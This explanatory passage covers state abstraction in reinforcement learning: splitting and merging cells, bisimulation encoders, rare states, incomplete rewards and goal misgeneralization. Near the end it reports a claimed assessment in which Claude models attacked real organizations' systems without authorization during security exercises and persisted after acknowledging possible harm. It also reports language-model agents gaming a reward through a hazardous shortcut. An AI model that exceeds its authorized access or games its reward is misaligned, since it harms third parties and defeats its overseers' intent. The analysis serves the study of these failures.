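Walsh and colleagues' method for reusing abstractions keeps every variable that at least one practice problem needed. This is a rough form of common refinement. Because the method keeps or drops whole variables, it can keep more distinctions than the common refinement does.

Keeping too many distinctions can also limit what an agent can reuse. Vereecken and colleagues call the overlap between two tasks' abstract states the "transfer cover", and an agent can transfer a policy only within it. If its abstract states record the colour of a door, for instance, what it learned about red doors doesn't apply to blue ones. Vereecken and colleagues group states by predicted outcomes, features that affect reward but aren't tied to a particular task. They prove that this grouping allows optimal transfer between tasks in which a fixed plan does as well as reacting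 to each state. They also add reusable skills, such as unlocking a door, to extend transfer beyond the overlap.

Some sets of tasks need no extra distinctions however large they grow. Mustakim and Lehnert (2026), in *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, give an example based on the children's game "hot and cold". An agent searches an infinite grid for a goal and, after each move, observes only whether it moved closer ("warm") or farther away ("cold"). Eight abstract states, which stand for directions of movement, are enough to find the goal in nearly the shortest time. The agent trains from starting points within three steps of the goal, and the same eight states are still enough when it starts much farther away.

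Mustakim and Lehnert's bounds help explain why having few cells is useful here. An agent's possible loss on a new task grows with the share of time it spends in situations it didn't meet in training. The agent can meet only finitely many histories in training, and longer searches produce new ones. But if it groups all histories into finitely many cells, it can learn what to do in every cell.

The tasks all have the same reward and differ in where the agent starts. A different goal could require far more cells. If the agent also had to return to its starting point, it would need to remember how far it had travelled in each direction, and no finite number of cells can record that on an infinite grid.

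## Finding the relevant distinctions from data

A designer who knows the rules of a problem can often work out which states may share a cell, but an agent that has only its own experience must infer the cells from data. It can start with a few large cells and split any whose states turn out to differ, or start with the full description and merge states that turn out to be alike.

Splitting needs little data at first, but it can miss distinctions that appear only when several variables are combined. For example, each parity switch seems useless by itself, so a learner that examines one switch at a time finds no reason to split. A learner that starts with all 20 switches won't miss the pattern, but it needs data from about a million states before it can compare them.

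### Splitting cells with U-tree

Andrew McCallum developed the best-known splitting methods in the 1990s. In *Overcoming Incomplete Perception with Utile Distinction Memory*, he proposed that an agent should split a state only when doing so helps it predict utility, meaning future reward. The agent then creates as much memory as its task needs, which may be far less than it would need to model everything it can perceive. But *Instance-Based State Identification for Reinforcement Learning* lists this method among several that need a very large number of training steps.

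U-tree, which McCallum published in 1995, keeps the same principle but works from stored individual experiences. According to *Learning to Use Selective Attention and Short-Term Memory in Sequential Tasks*, it handles two problems together: observations with too much detail, and observations that leave out something important. A split can therefore use either a variable that the agent sees now or one that it saw a few steps ago. The cells are the leaves of a tree, which grows as follows:

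1. Begin with a single cell and collect experience.
2. Take a candidate variable and sort the experiences in a cell by its value.
3. Estimate the future reward after each experience, as the reward received plus the discounted value of the next cell.
4. If the estimates differ between the groups by more than chance would explain, split the cell on that variable.

This test preserves more distinctions than an agent needs to choose actions, because it separates states by their future reward. In Taxi, with enough data, U-tree would separate destinations at different distances even before the taxi picks up the passenger.

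Jong and Stone point out that step 3 is circular. The estimates depend on the current cells, and the cells depend on the estimates, so U-tree isn't guaranteed to converge on an optimal abstraction. For example, suppose a variable determines whether the agent goes on to room D or room E. Room D gives a reward of 5. Room E has two buttons, one giving 5 and the other 1, and a lamp that shows which is which. Until U-tree splits room E by the lamp, each button seems to be worth 3. The variable therefore seems to make a difference of 2, and U-tree splits the earlier cell. Once the agent has learned to use the lamp, it gets 5 in either room, and the earlier split is unnecessary. If room D gives 3 instead, U-tree makes the opposite mistake and leaves the earlier cell unsplit, because the two rooms look equally good until the agent can use the lamp.

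### Testing whether a variable can be dropped

Jong and Stone instead learn to act with all the variables first, then test whether a single action is optimal for every value of the variable they might drop.

One learning run isn't enough to find the relevant distinctions, because the learned values of equally good actions differ by chance. In a four-state example, Left and Right both yield 3 in the rich state, but after one run of 50 episodes, the learned values were 3.00 for Left and 2.60 for Right. In the poor state, where Right is better, the learned values correctly favoured Right. A designer who trusted these numbers would conclude that the agent must distinguish the rich state from the poor one when choosing its second action, although Right is optimal in both.

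The remedy is to run Q-learning 25 times and compare the results statistically. For a state $s'$ and two actions $a$ and $a'$, a Wilcoxon signed-ranks test takes the 25 differences between their learned values and produces a number $p_{s',a,a'}$. This number is close to 0 if $a$ is worse than $a'$, close to 1 if it is better, and random if they are equally good. The test for a whole set of merged states combines these numbers:

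$$p = \max_a \; \min_{s'} \; \min_{a' \neq a} \; p_{s',a,a'}.$$

Here $s'$ ranges over the states that differ from $s$ only in the variable under test. Each action gets the score of its least favourable comparison, and $p$ is the score of the best action. If $p$ is above 0.05, the variable counts as irrelevant at $s$. In the four-state example, $p$ was 0.367 and 0.731 for $Y$, and 0.001 and 0.000 for $X$, so the agent can ignore $Y$ but not $X$.

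The test treats a variable as irrelevant until the data show otherwise, so too little data leads to too much merging. With only four runs, the smallest p-value this Wilcoxon test can produce is $1/16$, or 0.0625, and every variable would pass as irrelevant. Jong and Stone also describe a second test that uses less experience but much more computation. It estimates the transition probabilities from one run, draws many possible MDPs that fit the data, solves each one, and counts how often each action is best.

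Testing every set of variables in every state would be impossible in a large problem. Jong and Stone tested single variables first, and larger sets only if their members had passed. They tested only the states the taxi visited on 20 trips, then used a rule-learning program to extend the results to other states.

The program found the rule that the destination matters only once the passenger is aboard. Another rule was too broad, treating the taxi's row as irrelevant whenever a passenger is aboard and the taxi is in the easternmost column. Going west is usually right there, but not for a passenger bound for Green, in the north-east corner. The taxi then has to go North until it reaches the top row and choose Putdown. If it ignores its row, it can't tell when to switch, and no single action will deliver the passenger.

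Jong and Stone allowed for such errors by turning each abstraction into an option that the agent can choose not to use. They tested the options on 10-by-10 versions of Taxi, with new obstacles and a landmark near each corner. The agent had to relearn what to do in each option but kept the rules for which variables to ignore. In results averaged over 25 trials, the agent reached an optimal policy much faster than ordinary Q-learning, even though it had more values to estimate.

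The comparison leaves out the experience needed to find the rules. The 25 runs on the small map took about 75,000 steps each, or nearly 1.9 million in total, while the learning curves for the large maps cover one million steps. The search is therefore worthwhile only if the agent can reuse the rules in several new problems.

### When there is enough data to refine

A coarse abstraction pools more experience in each abstract state, so its estimates converge sooner. But if it merges states that need different actions, more data won't correct the mistake.

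A one-decision game illustrates the trade-off. A lamp shows one of ten colours, all equally likely, and the player presses Left or Right. For every colour except red, Left wins with probability 0.6 and Right with probability 0.4. For red, the probabilities are reversed. The player first tries each button the same number of times with every colour, then always chooses the button with more wins in the current cell, tossing a coin to break ties. The table gives the expected number of wins lost per 1,000 later games, compared with perfect play.

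| Trials of each button per colour | Ignore colour | Separate all ten colours | Separate only red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | 80 | 44 |
| 5 | 28 | 53 | 10 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| 80 | 20 | 1 | less than 1 |

A player who ignores colour never gets below 20, because Left is the wrong button for red. A player who separates all the colours has a tenth as much data in each cell, and needs 21 trials of each button per colour to do better. Separating only red is best in every row, but the player has to discover that red is the exception.

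Jiang, Kulesza and Singh (2015), in *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove a bound that separates the two kinds of error. Suppose a planner estimates a model of $K$ cells and $m$ actions from a fixed set of data, with at least $n$ samples for each action in each cell. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the value loss in any state is at most

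$$\frac{2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left[\varepsilon_R + \frac{\gamma R_{\max}\,\varepsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)} + \frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2Km}{\delta}}\,\right].$$

$\varepsilon_R$ is the largest difference between a state's reward and the average for its cell, and $\varepsilon_T$ is the largest total difference in transition probabilities. These terms measure the bias of the abstraction and don't depend on the amount of data. The square-root term measures the noise in the estimates and shrinks as $n$ grows.

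A planner doesn't know $\varepsilon_R$ and $\varepsilon_T$, so it can't compare the bounds for two abstractions directly. Jiang and colleagues give a test for choosing between a coarse abstraction and a finer one. The planner computes action values with the coarse cells, then updates them once using the data from the fine cells. If any value changes by at least twice the noise term for the fine cells (with $\delta/3$ in place of $\delta$), the planner switches to the finer abstraction. Jiang and colleagues prove that the resulting loss bound is within a factor proportional to $1/(1-\gamma)$ of the bound for the better abstraction.

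In the lamp game, the test compares the win rate for each colour with the overall rate. Left wins 40% of the time on red and 58% overall. With $\delta = 0.05$, the test usually detects this difference of 0.18 only after roughly 400 trials of each button per colour, about 20 times the break-even point in the table. It needs this many trials because its guarantee covers every possible problem, so a designer who can estimate the loss directly would refine much sooner.

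The proof also assumes independent samples. An agent that sees only cells while it explores may not get them, because merging states can make the next result depend on earlier ones. Starre, Loog and Oliehoek (2022) show in *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that this dependence breaks most of the standard guarantees for learning a model. They recover a guarantee for merging states with similar models by using inequalities that don't require independence.

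Another approach is to let the agent learn which abstraction to use. In *Efficient abstraction selection in reinforcement learning*, van Seijen, Whiteson and Kester give the agent extra internal actions, each of which selects one candidate abstraction. The agent can then learn the value of these choices as it does for its other actions.

### Choosing concepts that people can read

A designer may also want few distinctions so that people can understand the policy. Some policies first turn the state into answers to yes-or-no questions, called concepts, such as whether the paddle in a video game is above the centre. They then choose an action from those answers alone. Designers usually pick the concepts by hand.

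Raman, Milani and Fang (2026) automate the choice of concepts in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*. Their method starts with a policy that already works and compares two states by the largest difference between their action values, as Abel and colleagues did. It then looks for the set of at most $k$ concepts that minimizes the total difference between merged states, which is an NP-hard problem. In the experiments, the chosen concepts also had to separate at least 75% of the pairs of states in which the original policy takes different actions. Because the method evaluates concepts as a set, it can select two that are useful only together.

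In their small example, four squares form a loop, and the agent can go left, go right or stay. Squares 1 and 3 give a reward of 1 at every step, while 2 and 4 give none. One concept is whether the square's number is even, and another is whether it is a multiple of 3. With the first, the agent can stay on odd squares and move off even ones, for an average discounted return of 9.5 with $\gamma = 0.9$. With the second, it can recognize only square 3, so it has to keep moving on the other three squares, including square 1, where it should stay. Its average return is then 9.1.

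Raman and colleagues tested the method on five problems, allowing it a quarter of the available concepts in each. With every concept measured correctly, it earned 159% more reward than the best of three simpler methods in CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart), 28% more in MiniGrid (fetching a key to open a door), 44% more in a simulation of insulin dosing and 5% more in the video game Boxing. It did poorly in the video game Pong. When neural networks recognized the concepts from images, with some errors, the method matched or beat the simpler methods in all four problems tested, including Pong.

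They also compared the method's choices with people's for identifying birds from photographs. People had selected 112 of 312 concepts, and the method chose the same 112. With only 80 concepts, it performed within 0.6% of the human selection. But picking the concepts whose answers vary most also gave the same 112, so this task doesn't show that measuring relevance to decisions helps.

The guarantee covers a stricter version of the method than the one tested. The method also needs action values from a trained policy, so it makes the policy easier to read but doesn't make the original problem easier to learn.

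### Training signals for neural networks

When the state is an image, almost every observation is new, so an agent can't test cells one by one. It trains an encoder, a neural network that turns each image into a short list of numbers called a code. Images with similar codes lead to similar actions. The information the code keeps depends on the training signal, the error that training tries to reduce.

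A driver's camera shows the car's position and speed, a traffic light, a video billboard and the windscreen wipers. It isn't raining, so the wipers don't matter. A good code would keep the position, the speed and the light.

One signal is a bisimulation metric, which measures how much two states differ in their present and future rewards. The encoder learns to make the distance between two states' codes match an estimate of that metric. The codes then preserve anything that affects reward now or later, so they should keep the traffic light and discard the billboard and the wipers. They also keep distinctions the policy doesn't need if a reward varies in ways that the agent can't influence, as with the coffee robot's Friday bonus.

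An encoder trained on this signal can also discard differences the driver needs. Allen, Parikh and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that bisimulation methods may struggle when rewards are rare. If the driver has never received a reward, the encoder has no reward differences to separate the images and can give them all the same code. Many methods also measure distances only under the agent's current policy. If that policy stops at every light, red and green lead to the same rewards and can share a code, although the driver must tell them apart to improve.

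A second signal is how well a network can predict the agent's action from the codes before and after it. This works without rewards and preserves whatever reveals the effects of actions. It keeps the state of the wipers unnecessarily, because the driver controls them. It can also lose the color of the traffic light, which the policy needs, because the change in the car's position and speed already reveals whether the driver braked.

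Allen and colleagues prove with a four-state example that a code trained on this signal can also merge states with different futures. In a version of that example, two rooms each have a closet. The action Enter takes the agent from a room into its closet, and Leave takes it back to the same room. If the code merges the two closets, every change of place still reveals the action, but the code no longer shows which room the agent will return to.

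Allen and colleagues therefore add another task, in which a network must tell real pairs of successive states from shuffled ones. In a shuffled pair, the first closet may lead to the second room, and the network can tell that this pair is false only if the closets have different codes. They prove that two conditions, which these tasks approximate, together guarantee that the codes have the Markov property. However, the added task gives the encoder a reason to keep the billboard's video, because successive frames are easy to match.

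In a 6-by-6 grid shown as noisy images, an agent using an encoder trained on both training tasks learned as fast as one given the true coordinates. Training the encoder only to predict the action worked about as well there. In simulated robot-control tasks, adding the new training to an existing method sped up learning on four tasks and slowed it on one.

A third approach aims directly at exogenous variables, which change on their own. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, split the state into a relevant part $s$ and noise $\xi$ that satisfy

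$$p(s', \xi' \mid s, \xi, a) = p(s' \mid s, a)\, p(\xi' \mid \xi),$$

with a reward that depends only on $s$ and $a$. The billboard counts as noise under this definition, so the agent can ignore it without loss. The traffic light doesn't, because going through it on red can cause a crash. A filter that removes everything the agent can't control would keep too little, since it would remove both.

One way to find $s$ is to train the code to predict the next reward and its own next value, as the DeepMDP method does. Without the reward requirement, a code that is the same for every image would predict itself perfectly. Zhang and colleagues show that the two requirements together amount to the one-step standard. An encoder that keeps the whole image, including the billboard, also meets this standard, so this training ensures that the code contains enough information but doesn't force it to leave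 anything out.

Luo and colleagues prove that the original bisimulation metric assigns distance zero to two observations that differ only in noise. For a common version based on the current policy, their proof requires a policy that already ignores the noise. The guarantee is therefore partly circular, because the encoder is meant to help the agent learn such a policy.

### How much the distances help

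Luo and colleagues also tested whether matching distances helps in practice. They compared five such methods with DeepMDP and with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that trains the encoder only through the agent's ordinary learning from rewards. The tests covered 370 combinations of a simulated robot-control task and a distraction, such as random numbers inserted among the sensor readings or a video behind the robot.

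SimSR did best when the agent received sensor readings, and RAP did best with images. But SAC and DeepMDP, which don't match distances, were strong competitors. In further tests, most of SimSR's advantage on sensor readings came from two other parts of the method, predicting the next code and scaling all codes to the same length.

To isolate the effect of the distances, Luo and colleagues trained encoders on the distance signal alone and found that it only marginally improved how well they filtered out the distractions. This suggests that some gains reported in earlier studies and attributed to the distances may have come from other parts of the system, since those studies mostly reported only the agent's total reward. Some popular tests were also easy, because greyscale background videos added little difficulty, while random noise in every pixel remained hard to filter out.

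### Longer actions need fewer distinctions

Which distinctions an encoder has to keep also depends on how long each action lasts. A driver who plans single turns has to know which lane the car is in. If "drive to the shop" is one action, the driver can plan with only the car's rough location, because the driving skill handles lane choice.

*Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* proves that if two states lead to the same groups of states, with the same probabilities and rewards, under every short skill, they also do so under any longer skill made by joining short ones. A grouping that works for the short skills therefore works for the longer ones, and the longer ones may allow more states to be merged.

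An experiment tested this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. Noise limited how many bits each of its codes could carry, and separate agents were trained with skills of 5, 10, 16 and 20 steps. When the codes could carry many bits, all the agents reached the goal about equally often. As the limit tightened, success fell first for the agent with the shortest skills and last for the one with the longest.

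They then trained another network to recover parts of the robot's state from the codes. With 20-step skills, this network recovered the robot's position from a code of about 56 bits with an $R^2$ of 0.98, where 1 means perfect recovery. With 5-step skills, the code was about 121 bits and the $R^2$ was 0.90. At the same number of bits, codes for longer skills contained more information about position and less about the joints.

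Despite its smaller codes, the agent succeeded less often overall than the best of six earlier methods. Their average success rates on six navigation and manipulation tasks were 60% and 71.3%, respectively. In the larger maze for the four-legged robot, the rates were 49% and 91%.

The planner can ignore the joints only because a separate low-level policy, which carries out each skill, receives the full observation at every step, including the angle and speed of every joint.

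## When an ignored distinction turns out to matter

A planner can ignore a robot's leg joints as long as another part of the system controls them. But if every part of a system ignores a distinction that affects what the agent should do, the agent will eventually act wrongly. This can happen because the states concerned are too rare to affect the average, the stated reward omits something people care about, two features occur together in training but not later, or the agent has the relevant evidence but doesn't act on it.

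### Rare states

Suppose a program decides every minute whether to run a machine or stop it. Running it usually earns 1, and stopping it earns nothing. A warning lamp lights up at random in one minute out of 10,000, and running the machine during that minute causes an accident that loses 1,000.

A designer can judge a policy by its average loss, which weights each state by its share of visits $d(s)$, or by its loss in the worst state:

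$$\sum_s d(s)\,\big[V^*(s) - V^{\pi}(s)\big] \qquad \text{or} \qquad \max_s \big[V^*(s) - V^{\pi}(s)\big].$$

Treating each minute as a separate decision gives these results:

| Policy | Average reward | Average loss | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch the lamp | 0.9999 | 0 | 0 |
| Ignore it and always run | 0.8999 | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| Ignore it and always stop | 0 | 0.9999 | 1 |

A program that ignores the lamp should always run the machine if we judge it by its average reward, which is still 90% of the best possible, but it should always stop if we judge it by its reward in the worst state.

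The worst-case criterion does not account for probability, so a program following it would shut the machine down even if the lamp lit only once in a trillion minutes. The average is the right measure for a designer who wants to maximize expected reward and knows the accident's probability and penalty. But designers often have only rough estimates of both. If the penalty is more than 9,999, the program should always stop.

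Testing may not reveal the problem. In a trial of 10,000 minutes, there is a 37% chance that the lamp never lights, in which case a policy that ignores it looks perfect. The trial would have to last about 30,000 minutes to have a 95% chance of seeing the lamp light at least once. Yet a company that ran 1,000 of these machines day and night with that policy would have about 144 accidents a day.

The same problem arises with language models. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained for safety may give a harmful answer to a request only after thousands of attempts. If a model answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, it will give one such answer a day on average. Companies try to estimate these rates before release, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box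 Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's simulations of deployment lose precision when a behaviour is rare enough.

An average can also hide consistent failures in a few cases. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) reports that the most dangerous errors of 34 models were concentrated in a small set of medical questions. All 34 got the worst question wrong, and 33 made a high-risk error on it. Asking several models for a second opinion would have falsely reassured a doctor.

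Some theory deliberately allows for errors in rarely visited states. Mustakim and Lehnert weight each error by how often the agent visits the state, which lets them merge an endless corridor into two cells, the goal and everything else. But the result depends on which policy's visits they count. For a policy that always walks away from the goal, the whole corridor can become one cell, because that policy never reaches the reward. Their bound on the loss therefore includes the errors under both the optimal policy and the one derived from the abstraction. Data from a careful driver could mislead a designer in a similar way, since the driver seldom gets near the edge of the road.

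Hutter couldn't prove that merging states with approximately equal values is safe. Majeed conjectures that it fails only in states that rarely occur, so that the expected loss stays bounded. Even if this is true, it may not be very reassuring, because a program that always runs the machine also has a small expected loss.

### When the reward leaves something out

Suppose the dish-washing robot has another action, Blast, which cleans any plate at once but permanently stains the wallpaper. As before, the robot earns reward only for stacking clean plates, so a bisimulation ignores the wallpaper. The best policy blasts every dirty plate, and its value loss is zero, but only for the stated reward. If the owner also cares about the wallpaper, the robot will ruin it, and none of the tests for merging states can detect the mistake.

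Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, asked how much harm an incomplete reward can do. In their model, a person's utility $U(s)$ rises with each of the world's $L$ attributes. The possible states are those with $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ also rises with every attribute, so when $C(s) = 0$, raising one attribute requires lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The person gives a robot a proxy utility that depends on fewer than $L$ attributes, and the robot increases this proxy as far as it can.

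The first theorem in "Consequences of Misaligned AI" is that if the state of the world converges, every attribute omitted from the robot's objective ends up at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could reduce that attribute slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute the objective includes.

The second theorem determines when this is disastrous. It has two conditions:

- For every utility level $u$, the set of possible states with utility at least $u$ is compact. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than $u$.
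- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

Then, however low we set $u$, the robot eventually brings utility down to $u$ or below, whichever attributes the proxy includes. If compactness fails, some incomplete proxies are less harmful. For example, if two attributes always trade one for one, in both utility and resources, the robot could increase one forever at the expense of the other without changing total utility. Compactness typically holds when each further trade is worse than the last, as when people care more about something the less of it they have.

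Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. We can add numbers by choosing a starting point and a minimum of zero for each attribute:

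| Stage | Revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 each | 6.8 each | 4 | 17.6 |
| Midway | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout. Utility also rises at first, because revenue and engagement were scarce, but it ends below its starting level. A designer who checked only the first half of the process would conclude that the proxy worked. The theorem establishes that utility eventually declines, but not how soon the decline begins.

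The robot in this model may observe well-being perfectly and still sacrifice it, so dividing states into finer cells would not be enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two changes to how the robot works.

One remedy is to make the robot keep the omitted attributes constant. Any increase in a suitable proxy is then an increase in utility. However, the robot would have to track attributes that its reward leaves out, and an abstraction built for that reward may have merged states that differ in them. The dish-washing robot, for example, can't protect the wallpaper if states with intact and damaged wallpaper are in the same cell.

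The other is to let the person revise the proxy, or switch the robot off, at regular intervals. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because a robot that wastes resources could do great damage before the first review. But suppose the robot reduces omitted attributes only as far as it must to increase the proxy. The person can then choose the attributes with the highest sensitivity,

$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i},$$

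which is the utility gained per unit of resources. Near the current state, increasing this proxy also increases utility. In the recommendation example, revenue and engagement are the right choice until all four attributes reach 5, and the person should then switch the robot off. This works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up, and doesn't interfere with the switch.

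Value loss is an awkward measure of these harms because it compares a policy with the best possible one, and a policy can fall far short of the best and still be useful. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proposes two other reference points: the value if nobody deploys an agent, and the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. The closer an agent's performance comes to the second value, which is usually much lower, the more catastrophic it is. If the recommendation system would have stayed at 17.6 without the robot, and an arbitrary ranking is worth 10, the final value of 14.1 is about 45% of the way down from the first reference point to the second. A robot that knocks over a vase does only a tiny fraction as much harm on this scale.

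In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) measured the gap between stated and intended rewards in small grid worlds presented as text. In one world, all four language models tested tended to take a shortcut through a hazardous area, whether or not a supervisor was present. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 on the reward it could observe and 13.4 on a hidden score reflecting the designer's intention. When the researchers trained smaller models on the observed reward, the gap widened.

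The prompts didn't state the goal, so some of these failures may be misunderstandings. In a boat race, telling one model to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9 to 22, still far below the maximum of about 45. Misunderstanding can also look like good behaviour. Another model scored well on a test of whether it accepts being shut down only because it mistook the shutdown square for an object to collect.

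A reward can also fail by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies rewards learned from human judgments. If people rate a state highly because of what it leads to, the learner may reward the state for its own sake. The paper proves that, in a simple example, even slight confusion of means with ends can produce severely misaligned behaviour.

### Features that separate after training

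Even with the right reward, an agent can learn to ignore a variable that never made a difference in training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game where the player dodges obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agents generally ran past it to the end, still avoiding the obstacles. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent's skills carry over to the new levels but its behaviour serves the wrong goal.

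An agent that ignores the coin loses no reward in training, so more levels of the same kind would not correct it. Unlike the lamp, which lights occasionally, the coin is in its usual place in every training level. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a repeat of the experiment in which spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere.

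Varying a goal's location a little isn't always enough to stop agents from relying on where it usually appears. Langosco and colleagues used a maze where the goal was a piece of cheese in the top right-hand corner, and let the cheese appear in a gradually larger region. Agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, even though the corner was no longer a reliable guide to the cheese.

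It is also hard to predict which of two features an agent will follow. After learning to find a yellow line, Langosco and colleagues' agent chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, following colour rather than shape. But in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes and found that shape usually mattered more. The order of training also mattered, as agents trained first on one object and then on another often kept a preference for features of the first.

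A related failure affects agents that learn by copying an expert. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a system that learns to drive from recorded images. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. The system can match the recordings well by braking when the light is on, but on the road the light stays off until the system brakes. With the dashboard hidden, the same system has to learn to brake for a pedestrian ahead, and it drives better.

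De Haan and colleagues also cite an experiment by other researchers in a realistic driving game. One system received only the current view, and another also received the car's recent path.

| Measure | Current view only | With recent path |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recorded driving (perplexity) | 0.989 | 0.834 |
| Distance driven | 269 | 145 |
| Interventions needed | 1.30 | 2.94 |
| Collisions | 3.38 | 6.49 |

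The extra information helped the system predict what the expert did but made its own driving worse. A designer who used recordings to compare the versions with and without this information would have chosen the one that drove worse.

The problem persists in current robots. Many use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. If each training scene nearly always comes with the same instruction, the robot can work out what to do from the scene alone. *APT* (2026) makes this precise. Let $v$ be the image, $\ell$ the instruction and $a$ the action. The information that the instruction adds about the action can't exceed the uncertainty about the instruction once the robot has seen the image:

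$$I(a;\ell \mid v) \le H(\ell \mid v).$$

Suppose a scene comes with one instruction in 99% of the recordings and another in 1%. The right-hand side is then about 0.08 bits, so ignoring the instruction adds at most that much to the training error. But the robot will do the wrong task whenever the rarer instruction appears.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, tested six of these models by moving the requested object. Five reached almost exclusively for the place where it had been in training. The sixth, π0.5, reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts. When the researchers left the objects in place and requested a different one, three models still went to the original target's place. The other three, including π0.5 in most attempts, went to where the newly requested object had been in training. So a robot that responds to instructions may still be using them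 to recall a location instead of looking for the object.

Small accidents in the training data are enough to cause such errors. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) points out that a robot can identify its task from a shift in camera position or a change of background between tasks. In *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the model Being-H0.5 often grasped the upper of two objects, whatever the instruction. When the red object was on top, the model seemed to understand "red" but failed on "blue".

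### Evidence that doesn't change the action

Zhang and colleagues found that π0.5 could still locate the object after it was moved. When the instruction named an object, the part of the model that processes the name attended to the object's new position. The instruction could influence the movement either directly or through the image, and the researchers blocked each route in turn. By a stricter count of successful reaches, the unmodified model succeeded in 29 of 200 attempts. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, while blocking the direct route raised it to 64.

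The model therefore used the object's position, but the direct route often overrode it. With the objects in their usual places, 199 of 200 reaches still succeeded when the direct route was blocked, so ordinary tests would not have revealed the conflict. Strengthening one route and suppressing the other raised task success on moved objects from 16.6% to 40.8% without retraining.

A September 2026 assessment by the AI company Anthropic examines four more serious cases, in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems during security exercises. The models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

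In July, Anthropic concluded that the models attacked real targets because they thought the targets were part of the simulation, as they repeatedly wrote in their reasoning. Anthropic now thinks it gave too much weight to what the models wrote. It attributes the behaviour to "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing, and to recklessness in pursuing the task.

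The most worrying case involved Claude Mythos 5. When Anthropic showed other copies of the model individual pieces of evidence from the incident without the earlier context, they were much more likely to recognize a real system. Anthropic also reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more readily, but its actions didn't change meaningfully until the evidence was unambiguous, at which point it stood down.

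We can interpret this as a failure of abstraction, though Anthropic doesn't describe it that way. The model had to act differently in a real system and a simulated one. The record it was working from contained evidence of which it was in, but it mostly acted as if they were the same. This differs from aliasing, where the agent's observations can't distinguish the states.

The model may instead have distinguished the two cases well enough but given too much weight to finishing the task, in which case the fault would lie in its goals and not in how it grouped situations. The experiments don't settle this. The comparison with fresh copies suggests that the model misjudged the evidence, while its persistence after acknowledging possible harm suggests that its judgment had little influence on its actions.

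The other models failed differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. The model was much less likely to continue when given added clues that the attack was unauthorized, so the distinction it had neglected was between authorized and unauthorized targets. An internal research model first concluded that it was in a replica of the internet, then realized its mistake and stopped the attack. It may have stopped by luck, since it continued in most reruns.

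In a simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took it only after stating that the environment was simulated. Because the environment was in fact simulated, Anthropic is cautious about what this implies for real systems.

### Why finer distinctions aren't always safer

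An agent can do worse by keeping every distinction that could possibly matter. In the driving experiments, hiding the dashboard merged states that differed only in the brake light, and this made the policy safer.

A language model can fail in a similar way by distinguishing things it should treat alike. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a model that could respond to questions in two ways. One was to answer questions labelled A correctly and refuse those labelled B, and the other was the reverse. The questions were identical apart from their labels. When the researchers rewarded correct answers to A questions only, accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions. This shows that improvement in training can come with total failure elsewhere, though an artificial example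 doesn't show how often such failures occur naturally.

Each extra cell also needs data. Mustakim and Lehnert calculate how often an agent will find itself in a cell that it never met in training. If visits to $K$ cells in training and in use follow two unrelated patterns, each drawn at random from all the possible ones, the expected share of time is

$$\frac{K-1}{T+K-1}$$

after $T$ steps of training. With 1,000 steps, this is 9% for 101 cells and 50% for 1,001 cells. Real tasks usually have more in common with training than this assumes, so these figures are probably pessimistic. Still, an agent that keeps a distinction but has no experience of one side of it is little better off than one that ignores it.

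### Remedies

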